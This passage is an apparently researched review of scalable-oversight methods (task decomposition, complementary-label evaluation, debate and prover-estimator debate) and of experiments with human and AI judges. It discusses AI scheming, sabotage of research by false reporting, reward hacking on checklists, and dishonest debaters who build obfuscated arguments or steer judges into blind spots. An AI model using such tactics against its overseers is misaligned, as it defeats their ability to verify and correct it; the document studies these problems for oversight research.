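With 20 leaves and judges who are right 95% of the time, this comes to about 36%. For the whole to be right 95% of the time, the judges would need to be right on 99.7% of the leaves. (If their mistakes tend to occur together, on the same few outputs, the result is better than 36%, though never above 95%.)

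Asking several people the same leaf question can fix this. If 15 judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 95% of the time. The chance of getting all 20 leaves right is still only 36%, but 45 judges per leaf would raise it to 95%. If judges are right 50% of the time, the majority is too, however many people vote, and all 20 leaves come out right about once in a million attempts. If judges are right 30% of the time, voting makes things worse, because a majority of 15 is right only 5% of the time. Judges who share a misconception also gain much less from voting than these figures suggest.

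Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this approach to an extreme, with AI models in place of people. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake in a hundred moves would be expected to fail after about 100. The researchers had separate model calls work out each move and kept collecting votes until one answer led every other by a fixed number, m. If the right answer gets each vote with probability p and has a single rival, it wins with probability

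p^m / (p^m + (1 − p)^m)

At p = 0.7 and a required lead of eight votes, the correct answer wins 99.9% of the time, after about 20 votes on average. The system completed more than a million steps without an error, using fairly small models. But the researchers supplied the split into steps, and voting helps only when p is above 0.5. Below that, requiring a bigger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

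An overseer deciding only whether to reject the report on hospital stays doesn't need every verdict to be right, because one reviewer finding one real flaw is enough. The danger is false alarms, since each extra part gives reviewers another chance to object to something sound. Suppose again that there are 1,000 reports, and 100 of them have a flaw in exactly one part. Reviewers independently object to 70% of flawed parts and 10% of sound ones, and any objection flags the whole report.

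| Design | Flawed reports flagged (of 100) | Sound reports flagged (of 900) | Odds that a flagged report is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four parts, one reviewer each | 78 | 310 | about 1 to 4 |
| Four parts, majority of three reviewers each | 80 | 97 | about 1 to 1.2 |
| Twenty parts, one reviewer each | 96 | 791 | about 1 to 8 |
| Four parts, reviewers at chance (10% of all parts) | 34 | 310 | 1 to 9 |

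With twenty parts, the reviewers catch nearly every flaw but also flag 88% of the sound reports, so a flag is almost no evidence of a flaw. Splitting more finely helps only if reviewers become more accurate on the smaller parts. If reviewers' errors are independent, having three of them check each part is very effective, because they rarely all make the same false objection.

Reviewers might also be good at checking data, code and statistics but no better than chance at checking inference. With one reviewer for each of these four parts, they would still catch 78% of flaws in the first three. But they would flag a report with faulty inference 34% of the time, exactly as often as a sound report. Reporting results separately for each type of flaw would reveal this.

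### Small questions can still be hard

These calculations depend on how accurately people judge the leaves, and even specialists can find this hard. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to check single claims from AI-written research reports. The specialists had all published in the relevant field and had proposed the reports' research questions themselves. On 143 hidden claims with known answers, they were right 60.8% of the time. Since 120 of these claims contained planted errors, this figure mostly measures how often the specialists caught errors, not how often they rejected sound claims. (Anyone who rejected everything would have scored 84%.) Still, it shows that they missed many errors. Even a one-sentence claim can take hours to check, because the evidence is spread across other papers.

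The specialists did much better when they had an argument to examine. When an AI agent disagreed with a specialist's verdict, it presented its evidence, and the specialist decided whether to change the verdict. Accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round and 90.9% after three, with a stronger agent each time. In the first round, the agent alone was right on about 73% of the claims, so the specialists did better than they would have by always deferring to it. They accepted its verdict in 80% of the cases where they had been wrong and it was right, and kept their own in 83% of the cases where they had been right and it was wrong. When both had been wrong, the specialists never arrived at the right answer.

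The evidence that accompanies each part also matters. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and had a language model judge the rumours. They measured its performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Without splitting, the model scored 0.56. When it received the correct verdict on each small claim and the passages relevant to that claim, it scored 0.63. When it received the correct verdicts but the same full set of articles after every small claim, it scored 0.59, and the gain was not statistically significant.

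Real overseers don't have correct verdicts on the small claims. When Akhter and colleagues replaced the correct verdicts with the model's own, the score fell to 0.60 with matched passages and to 0.43 with the repeated articles. On a separate collection of claims from many fields, the model also did significantly worse with split claims, repeated articles and no verdicts than with whole claims.

Akhter and colleagues also recommend letting a judge answer "unverified". One of their models did so for 35% of the small claims, and the other for 16%. With matched passages, the more cautious model's verdicts led to final results about as good as the other's, although it was clearly worse at judging small claims. This evidence is only suggestive, because the scores varied a lot between runs and the cautious model almost never recognised a false claim. The advice is sensible for human judges too,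 provided the rule for combining verdicts does not count "unverified" as a pass.

### Flaws that no part contains

Judges can answer every leaf question correctly and still miss a flaw, because splitting a judgement takes each part out of its context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model that Wu and colleagues trained was given only the passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. A judge who saw only the passage might well have approved that summary.

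Some information is spread too thinly to show up in any single part. Wu and colleagues give the example of resentment that builds over a whole novel through details too small for any chapter summary. A research report can have the same problem. If its authors settled every doubtful choice in favour of their hypothesis, each choice might look reasonable on its own, and a reviewer would have to see many of them together to notice the pattern. Wu and colleagues included summaries of earlier passages as context, which helped the model but made each part longer, and with enough added context the reviewer would be back to judging the whole.

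Omissions from a checklist are more dangerous when a model trains on the combined verdict. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to satisfy checklists for medical answers. Strong AI judges who used the checklists preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the checklists, judges of the same class preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The judges without checklists may have made mistakes too, but a reversal this large is what one would expect if the trained model had improved on the listed criteria and got worse at things the lists left out, such as precision, relevance and brevity.

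If an AI system proposes how to split the judgement, it may produce an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument whose steps are arranged so that nobody can find the wrong one. Obfuscated arguments are a central problem for debate as an oversight method.

### Parts that remain matters of judgement

Some questions break down into leaf questions that are not factual. Bowkis and colleagues discuss research on whether a future AI system is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. One leaf question might be how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving test model is to the real system. They call this a fuzzy task, one without clear criteria for a good answer, and experts may well disagree about it. Existing oversight schemes depend on one person being able to answer each leaf question clearly and correctly. If that person overrates the experiment's relevance,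 any safety assessment that relies on it may be wrong.

Even so, Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition helps if the fuzzy parts are easier to judge than the whole. A designer can test this on questions that specialists can answer by checking whether non-specialists judge the parts more accurately than the whole.

Combining the answers is a separate problem. Assessing whether a system is safe requires combining many uncertain findings, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that the uncertainties will be correlated because the AI agents doing the research share training data and weights, the human reviewers share biases, and the studies share methods and assumptions. Ten papers might each provide evidence that a system is not scheming but all depend on the same theory of how models behave.

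Suppose the ten papers leave a 0.1% chance that the system is scheming if the theory is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. The overall chance of scheming is then about 2%, roughly twenty times what someone would report if they took the theory for granted. Checking the papers one at a time would not reveal this, because each could be correct given its stated assumptions.

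An overseer could make the dependencies easier to trace by asking an AI agent to pick out a few key papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose having agents produce a small number of new studies that capture what the larger body of research found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and its success would measure how much they had captured. People could then check far less material. This is a suggestion for future work, and someone would still have to judge how the remaining studies depend on one another.

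### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes a question can't be split into parts, but several people each know something about the answer. A cardiologist may not know what illness a patient has but still be sure it isn't a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses judgements like this to estimate how often an AI system is right, without anyone needing to know all the answers.

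The method applies to questions with K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the overseer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer is in their field. If the specialist says yes, the overseer learns the correct answer, and otherwise gets a *complementary label*, an option that is definitely wrong. The overseer then calculates q, the share of questions with complementary labels on which the AI system avoided the option the specialist had ruled out.

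A system that is right always avoids that option. A system that is wrong has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and because the overseer picked the specialist at random, it has chosen the ruled-out one with probability 1/(K − 1). If A is the system's accuracy, then 1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), and rearranging gives the estimate

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 0.9, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

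Complementary labels carry less information than full answers, so the overseer needs more of them. Matching the precision of one full answer takes 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. That is about 4 labels for a system that is right 70% of the time on four-option questions, and 71 for a system that is right 20% of the time on 16-option questions.

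Yin and colleagues tried the method on standard AI tests. On medical exam questions, 300 complementary labels gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the full answer key. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the average was a point off, but the three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Combining complementary labels with 300 full answers worked better and came within a point of the answer key in four of five comparisons. In the fifth, on a small set of graduate-level science questions, the estimate was more than 5 points too high.

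The researchers also used the estimates to guide an automated search for better ways of prompting and combining models. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three tests. The comparison somewhat favours the automated search, because the researchers tried two ways of scoring the candidate systems and reported whichever worked better.

Yin and colleagues generated all the labels from known answers instead of asking specialists, so the experiments show that the statistics work when specialists never make mistakes. The method also needs questions with a fixed list of options, although the researchers think some open-ended problems can fit this format. For example, if nobody knows why a software product is failing, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault is in theirs.

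The method fails if the specialists do no better than chance even in their own fields. The options they rule out would then be unrelated to the right answers, and an AI system would choose a ruled-out option one time in K, whatever its ability. With four options, the formula would give every system an accuracy of about 25%.

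## Debate: the rules, the guarantees and what they assume of the judge

Decomposition needs a judge to answer every leaf question and someone to check the split for gaps. Debate gives most of that work to an opposing AI model, which is rewarded for winning, so the judge may have to answer only one leaf question.

### How the game works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two models. Both see a question, and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave more true and useful information. Developers train the models by having them play many such games, and can then skip the debate and use a model's initial answer.

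In one example, a person asks where to go on holiday. The first model, Alice, answers Alaska, and the second, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side doubts that it can change the judge's mind again, not when the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure after any earlier statement. Alice loses if she switches her answer to Hawaii, because switching concedes that Bali is better than Alaska.

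A full comparison would cover beaches, prices, weather and more, but the judge sees only one line of argument. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten claims, each of those depends on ten more, and so on for six levels. The lowest level then has a million claims, called leaves. If the conclusion is false and each step of reasoning is valid, at least one of the first ten claims is false, as is at least one of the ten beneath that claim, and so on down. An opponent who picks a false claim at every level reaches a false leaf after six choices. If all the claims are true, there is no false leaf to find. One leaf can therefore settle the question, provided the opponent can find a false claim at each level and the judge can tell whether the leaf is true.

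Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give an example from programming in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model writes a large change to a program, and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step to show the value is right. The reviewer picks one step, a call to a software library, and says the library doesn't behave as the coder claims. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A person can look up the version in a minute without understanding the rest of the code.

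Debate might even help judges who can't follow the material. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to one inference. The judge doesn't understand its technical terms, but may still see that the conclusion follows from the statements both sides accept. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and leave open whether people can reliably judge this way.

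The whole proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment.

### What the theorems guarantee

Irving and colleagues studied how far a weak judge could get in principle by replacing the person with a computer program that must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only questions it can solve within that time. If a model proposes an answer with evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. With enough rounds of debate between perfect players, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit.

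Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which half is wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 40 splits a single number is left. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime and do some addition and subtraction along the way.

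The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy rather than a forecast. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) makes the assumption more realistic. In its protocols, the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

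This is demanding for the honest side, which must write out an argument that people could in principle check from beginning to end. In the programming example, the coder would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The protocol does not help with knowledge that a model cannot justify in this form.

People also don't always give the same answer to the same question, so another version of the protocol treats the judge's answers as random. Suppose a model is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and must leave out studies with clear flaws. For each study, Alice states how likely a person is to call it flawed. If she says 75% and Bob objects, human raters vote on that study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

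The number of votes needed depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to the raters. If changing every probability by at most δ can change the probability of the final result by at most K × δ, the number of votes grows with K². If K stays fixed, it doesn't grow with the length of the argument. But even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require millions of votes on one disputed step. Proofs like this often use generous constants, so a practical version might need far fewer.

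These theorems guarantee that a debate gives the correct answer, meaning the one people would have reached by judging every step themselves. In the caffeine example, if the raters are at chance on whether a study is flawed, Alice can honestly say 50% every time and their votes will confirm it. The theorem still holds, but the review includes studies at random.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much of a debate the judge has to inspect. They describe a problem as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each combine two yes-or-no inputs. If the smallest circuit that solves the problem has s gates, the judge needs to read at most

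log₂(s) + 3

bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. Reading Bob's pointer takes log₂(s) bits, and the other three are the gate's output and its two inputs. That comes to about 23 bits for a million gates and 33 for a billion. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, no debate can manage with fewer than log₂(n), which is about 20 for a million-bit input. The paper also proves that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class than PSPACE.

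The judge has very little to read, but the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Most of the bits the judge reads serve only to locate the disputed gate. The verdict depends on the three bits at that gate, and a judge who does no better than chance on those gains nothing from having so little to read.

Researchers turned to competing models partly because older theorems about checking a single model's work don't apply when the work depends on human judgement, which has no mathematical definition. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate's own assumptions may be unrealistic, because it needs two equally able models, one of them truthful. Developers can make the debaters equally able by using the same model for both, but truthfulness has to come from training. The paper shows that one model can convince a weak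 judge without an opponent if the conclusion would survive a small share of wrong human answers, because the judge then only needs to spot-check. If the conclusion can survive 1% of the answers being wrong, their most efficient protocol needs on the order of 100 checks. If it depends on every answer, the judge would have to check them all. This tolerance for error doesn't help judges at chance, who get half of all yes-or-no questions wrong.

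### When the judge of the leaf is at chance

Irving and colleagues note that two models can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin. Debaters are in the same position when the judge is at chance on the leaf question. If the winner of each debate gains 1 point and the loser loses 1, each side wins half its debates whether or not it is honest, so an honest debater averages zero points. Stronger debaters and longer debates don't change this unless they lead to a question the judge can answer.

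A judge who is only slightly better than chance is enough to restore the incentive to be honest. If the honest side always reaches the decisive leaf and the judge is right about it with probability p, the honest side earns 2p − 1 points per debate on average. The last column of the table shows how many independent debates are needed for the average score to differ from zero by two standard errors.

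| Judge's accuracy on the leaf | Honest side's average reward | Debates needed to see the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | no difference to find |
| 51% | 0.02 | about 10,000 |
| 55% | 0.10 | about 400 |
| 70% | 0.40 | about 20 |
| 30% | −0.40 | about 20, in favour of lying |

Repeating debates also makes the result more reliable. The protocol for random judges guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, but the majority result of 65 independent debates would be right about 95% of the time.

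Debate also avoids the build-up of errors that left a 20-leaf decomposition right only 36% of the time, even with judges who were right on 95% of the leaves. In a debate over the same 20 leaves, the judge gives only one verdict, so the result could be right 95% of the time. But that holds only if the judge is equally accurate on every leaf, and the debating models choose which leaf the judge sees.

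### Steering towards the judge's blind spots

Suppose a judge is right on 70% of leaf questions outside a blind spot but only 30% of those inside it, and 5% of the questions people normally ask fall inside. On an ordinary sample, the judge scores 68%. If a dishonest debater can steer half of all debates into the blind spot, the judge is right on only 50% of the leaf questions that decide them. If every debate ends there, the honest debater loses 70% of the time. Neither debater has to know why the judge is wrong, because training rewards whichever arguments win. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar effect in AI-written research.

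An honest opponent can sometimes steer the debate back to claims the judge can assess more reliably. But Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have to refute it with true premises that the judge rejects. Designers can check for some of these problems by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the judge is still changing sides after every statement at the end, the debate hasn't settled the question.

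In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) explain what an AI developer would have to show about such errors. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one, largely by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate so that it learns to answer honestly.

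Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every possible argument and counterargument and consults a judge at the end of each branch. The developer must show that this procedure would give true answers and that the debate gives roughly the same answers with a fraction of the work. Human error affects whether the procedure's answers would be true. Random errors should cancel out during training, but systematic errors won't, so the developer must show that they stay below some limit. Because a model would usually replace the human judge, the developer must also show that the model's judgements don't differ systematically from human ones.

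Buhl and colleagues suggest holding trial debates to measure human error. In mathematics, a developer could compare verdicts with known answers, but success there might not carry over to fields without known answers. In those fields, the developer could look for known biases but might miss unknown ones. Nobody yet knows how much systematic error would be acceptable. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and do not think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with the methods available when they wrote.

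Irving (2025) points out in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that a judge with a low measured error rate on ordinary questions may still be wrong on most of the strange ones that trained debaters bring up. A designer should therefore plant flaws in leaf questions from debates between trained models, as well as in ordinary ones.

Irving also proposes a rule to make debate more cautious. Alice defends a claim. Bob fixes a classifier in advance that picks out a small share of questions, ε, and he may overwrite the judge's answers to them. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any small set of answers that the judge might have got wrong. This works in theory for debaters with unlimited computing power, but it is unclear what happens with real ones.

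The rule can also be far too strict. With a million possible questions and ε = 1%, Bob may overwrite 10,000 answers. If Alice's claim depends on only 500 answers, he can overwrite them all and defeat the claim even if it is true. Measuring ε over only the questions that come up in debates would reduce the number he may overwrite, but then someone has to show that judges are rarely wrong on those questions, which is the hard part.

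### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can fail even if the judge answers every leaf question correctly, because the honest debater may not know which leaf to choose. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that neither side could find.

Factoring large numbers gives the clearest example. A fast test shows that the product of two huge primes isn't prime, but there is no known practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the range of possible factors into two parts, and says that neither contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but can't tell which without finding a factor, so they have to guess which one to challenge. The dishonest debater then splits that range in the same way.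 If each guess has a fifty-fifty chance of being right, the chance that 20 in a row are right is about one in a million. The judge could easily check whether one small number divides another, but almost always ends up checking a true statement.

The judge can't simply side with whoever claims there is an error somewhere, since a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees a long chain of claims in which every step anyone checks is almost certainly correct. Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would defeat debate. An honest debater might persuade the judge that anyone could find a mistake in the proof of the fast test if there was one, whereas finding a factor is very hard. They found other cases much harder to tell apart, and thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions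 in their study.

A dishonest debater can defend a false answer with a series of claims that would each probably be true if the answer were right, but in fact have about a 50% chance of being true. The debater argues that each claim supports the answer. After ten such claims, the chance that all of them are true is only about one in a thousand, assuming they are independent. But the debater doesn't know which ones are false, so it isn't hiding anything that an opponent could expose.

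The physics debates also required very fine judgements. In one honest argument, the largest disagreement at any leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest side, judges often needed to be at least 99% confident in a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. A judge who is only slightly better than chance falls far short of that standard.

If no debater can find the error in an argument, the judge has to check steps at random. When an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who never errs must check 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are small enough to search this way, or robust enough that only many errors would overturn them. They think many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither.

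### Prover-estimator debate

In most earlier versions of debate, the opponent chose which step to attack, so an honest opponent had to locate the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* removes that requirement. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of subclaims is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong and splits it again.

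In each round, Alice must also say whether Bob's last estimate for the claim under discussion was too high, too low or about right. Bob's probabilities for the new subclaims imply a new probability for that claim. Alice gains the difference between the old and new probabilities if she named the right direction, and loses it if she named the wrong one. In the last round, a human verdict replaces the new probability.

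To see why this helps against obfuscation, suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime, splits the possible factors into ten ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one of her ten statements is false, but not which. He gives each a 90% chance of being true and rules out all ten being true together, so he rejects her conclusion. Assume for simplicity that the judge can check a range directly. If Alice picks a statement and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing unless she knows where the factor is.

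The main theorem has two parts. Completeness means that an honest Alice can do well against any Bob, provided that she can answer all her own subclaims and that her argument is stable. With d levels of splitting and a stability parameter ρ, she can expect to earn at least

1 / ρ^(d+1)

on nearly all questions. Soundness means that for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob who can keep her average reward to at most

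P / ρ^(d+1) + η

where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. An Alice who is right on 60% of questions can therefore earn only about 60% of the honest reward, plus the margin.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. In the paper's example, two-thirds of studies find a drug effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. A proof with ten steps that must all be right has ρ = 10. If each step has a 10% chance of being wrong and exactly one always is, the proof always fails.

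With ten subclaims at each of five levels and a randomly chosen path through them, developers would need about 100,000 training debates on average to find a single hidden error. With ρ = 4, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 1,000 to give a useful signal. The protocol rejects true arguments that are unstable because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. This makes it less useful but doesn't make it accept falsehoods. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check mathematical subclaims and using the protocol for questions that depend on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

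The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others). The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim taken separately. Three researchers who joined as authors for the new version found and fixed the mistake.

Even the corrected theorem leaves a lot for experiments to settle. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the honest reward is 1/4,096, so η has to be much smaller than that, and the limit on Bob's computation grows as 1/η². That limit also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so Alice can offer only a few at a time. The proof that a suitable Bob exists relies on a procedure that would need to know the right answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds such a Bob. The guarantee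 is about average rewards, so the judge may still be wrong on individual questions.

The protocol still needs a competent judge. Every round but the last compares Bob's estimates with one another, so only the final human verdict can check them against the facts. If that verdict is a coin flip, Bob can say 50% at every leaf and lose nothing on average.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing protocols also have no good way to combine correlated evidence. If ten papers all depend on the same theory, a debate that examines one paper in ever more detail may never reach the theory. One debater would have to raise the shared assumption as a separate claim, and the judge would have to decide how much it weakens the other nine papers.

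### Whether a little verification can make debate worse

Checking a few facts before deciding can arguably do more harm than checking none. A judge might check a statement from the honest side that is true in substance but wrong in some detail, and turn against that side when the check fails. Or the judge might confirm a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side and trust the rest of its case more.

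The argument can't be right for every judge. A judge who knows how reliable the checks are can ignore them when they add nothing, so for a given debate they can't lower that judge's expected accuracy. Suppose a judge who only reads the debate is right 90% of the time, and a single check points to the honest side 80% of the time, independently of the judge's errors. A judge who weighs the two correctly keeps the original verdict whatever the check shows and is still right 90% of the time, while one who always follows the check is right only 80% of the time. With two independent checks of this kind, it makes sense to change the verdict only if both go against it, which raises accuracy to about 93%.

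If a judge is at chance after reading the debate, following the same check would instead raise their accuracy from 50% to 80%. The danger is therefore greatest for judges who already do well and put too much trust in one or two checks.

Dishonest debaters can also make checks less informative by saying things that are true but beside the point. Suppose 90% of a dishonest debater's statements are of this kind and pass a check, compared with 95% of an honest debater's statements. A pass on a randomly chosen statement then multiplies the odds that its speaker is honest by only about 1.06. A judge who counts each pass in the speaker's favour will learn very little but may feel much more confident.

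An experiment by Irving and colleagues shows that a small amount of verification helps a judge more when the debaters choose where to use it. The judge, a simple program, had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could try every false digit and needed only one to succeed. The liar had to name each false digit in advance, and without that rule the honest debater won on only 74.4%. A judge trained on four pixels was right 48.2% of the time with random ones, and the honest debater won on 85.2% of the images with the rule in place. Every version gave the judge at least four pixels, so the experiment doesn't show whether a few pixels are better than none.

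## Experiments on critique and debate with weak judges

Debate and critique have had mixed results in experiments with people and language models as judges. Much of the difference depends on whether the judges had anything they could check.

### From critiques to debates about hidden texts

The simplest design uses a critic, a model asked to find flaws in another model's output. Saunders and colleagues (2022) showed people model-written critiques of summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) did the same with critiques of code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that both kinds helped people find flaws, although the critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote better critiques but produced outputs that were harder to criticise, so it is unclear whether a critic can keep up with the model it criticises.

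A critique leaves the judge to decide whether the critic is right, while a debate also lets the judge hear an opponent's reply. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with 19 people, most of them experienced competitive debaters, who took turns debating and judging. Each judge chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they had not read. The debaters had the story and could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine.

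These judges began at chance. In 91% of debates, they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. After debates that revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, they chose the right answer 84% of the time.

In consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, one person argued for a randomly assigned answer with no opponent. Judges were right 74% of the time, and dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. In about half of their errors, judges had failed to get the consultant to reveal key evidence that an opponent could have quoted.

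When GPT-4 did the arguing instead, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, a difference too small to be meaningful. The model chose poor quotes and lied unconvincingly. When it was a consultant, judges were more accurate if it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the one another model rated most persuasive. Human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and answers. AI judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%. More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference.

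In both studies, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always deferred to it would have been right 50% of the time. This is a reasonable model of an AI that might be trying to deceive its overseer. But doing better with debate than with such a consultant doesn't show that debate would improve on deferring to an AI that is right 90% of the time.

### Why verified quotes helped so much

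The judges couldn't see the story, but the debaters could show them real quotes from it. Suppose the question is why a character left a spaceship, and the honest debater quotes a line where she tells the captain she is ill. The dishonest debater can argue about what the line means but can't deny that it is in the story. The judge then only has to decide which answer the line supports. Each debater also has a reason to quote whatever the other left out.

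Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can provide verified evidence. Without such evidence, a dishonest debater could make up a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge who hasn't read the original story couldn't tell.

If the judge already has all the evidence, debaters can only point to parts of it and reason about them. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models to judge stronger ones on mathematics, code and logic, with nothing hidden from the judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes the effects in that study as weak or absent.

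The early successes therefore show mainly that debate is a good way to get evidence to a judge who lacks it. Debate could be very useful to a reviewer who has no time to read thousands of pages of an AI agent's records, if software can confirm the quotes. The successes are much weaker evidence that debate would help a reviewer who has read everything and still can't follow it.

### Judges who start with false beliefs

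In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment without verified quotes. They recruited about 690 people online, of whom 507 remained after exclusions for reasons such as failing an attention check. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again, with instructions not to look anything up. Both debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and each made three speeches of up to 100 words.

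One question was about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government supported research into such flights and then gave up because they weren't viable. The debater assigned to the false statement told judges that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge who doesn't know about Concorde has no way to check whether such flights existed.

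Of the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, 41.3% were right before and 57.6% were right after. The debate changed 19 people's answers from wrong to right and only 4 from right to wrong, so the improvement was significant.

The judges' starting score of 41.3% was below chance partly because of how the researchers chose the sample. They first asked each person about the general topic, for example whether anyone had ever developed reliable supersonic aircraft, and then kept the numbers who were right and wrong roughly equal. People with a false general belief also tended to choose the false specific statement. The 45 judges with false beliefs scored 20% before the debate, and the other 47 scored 62%.

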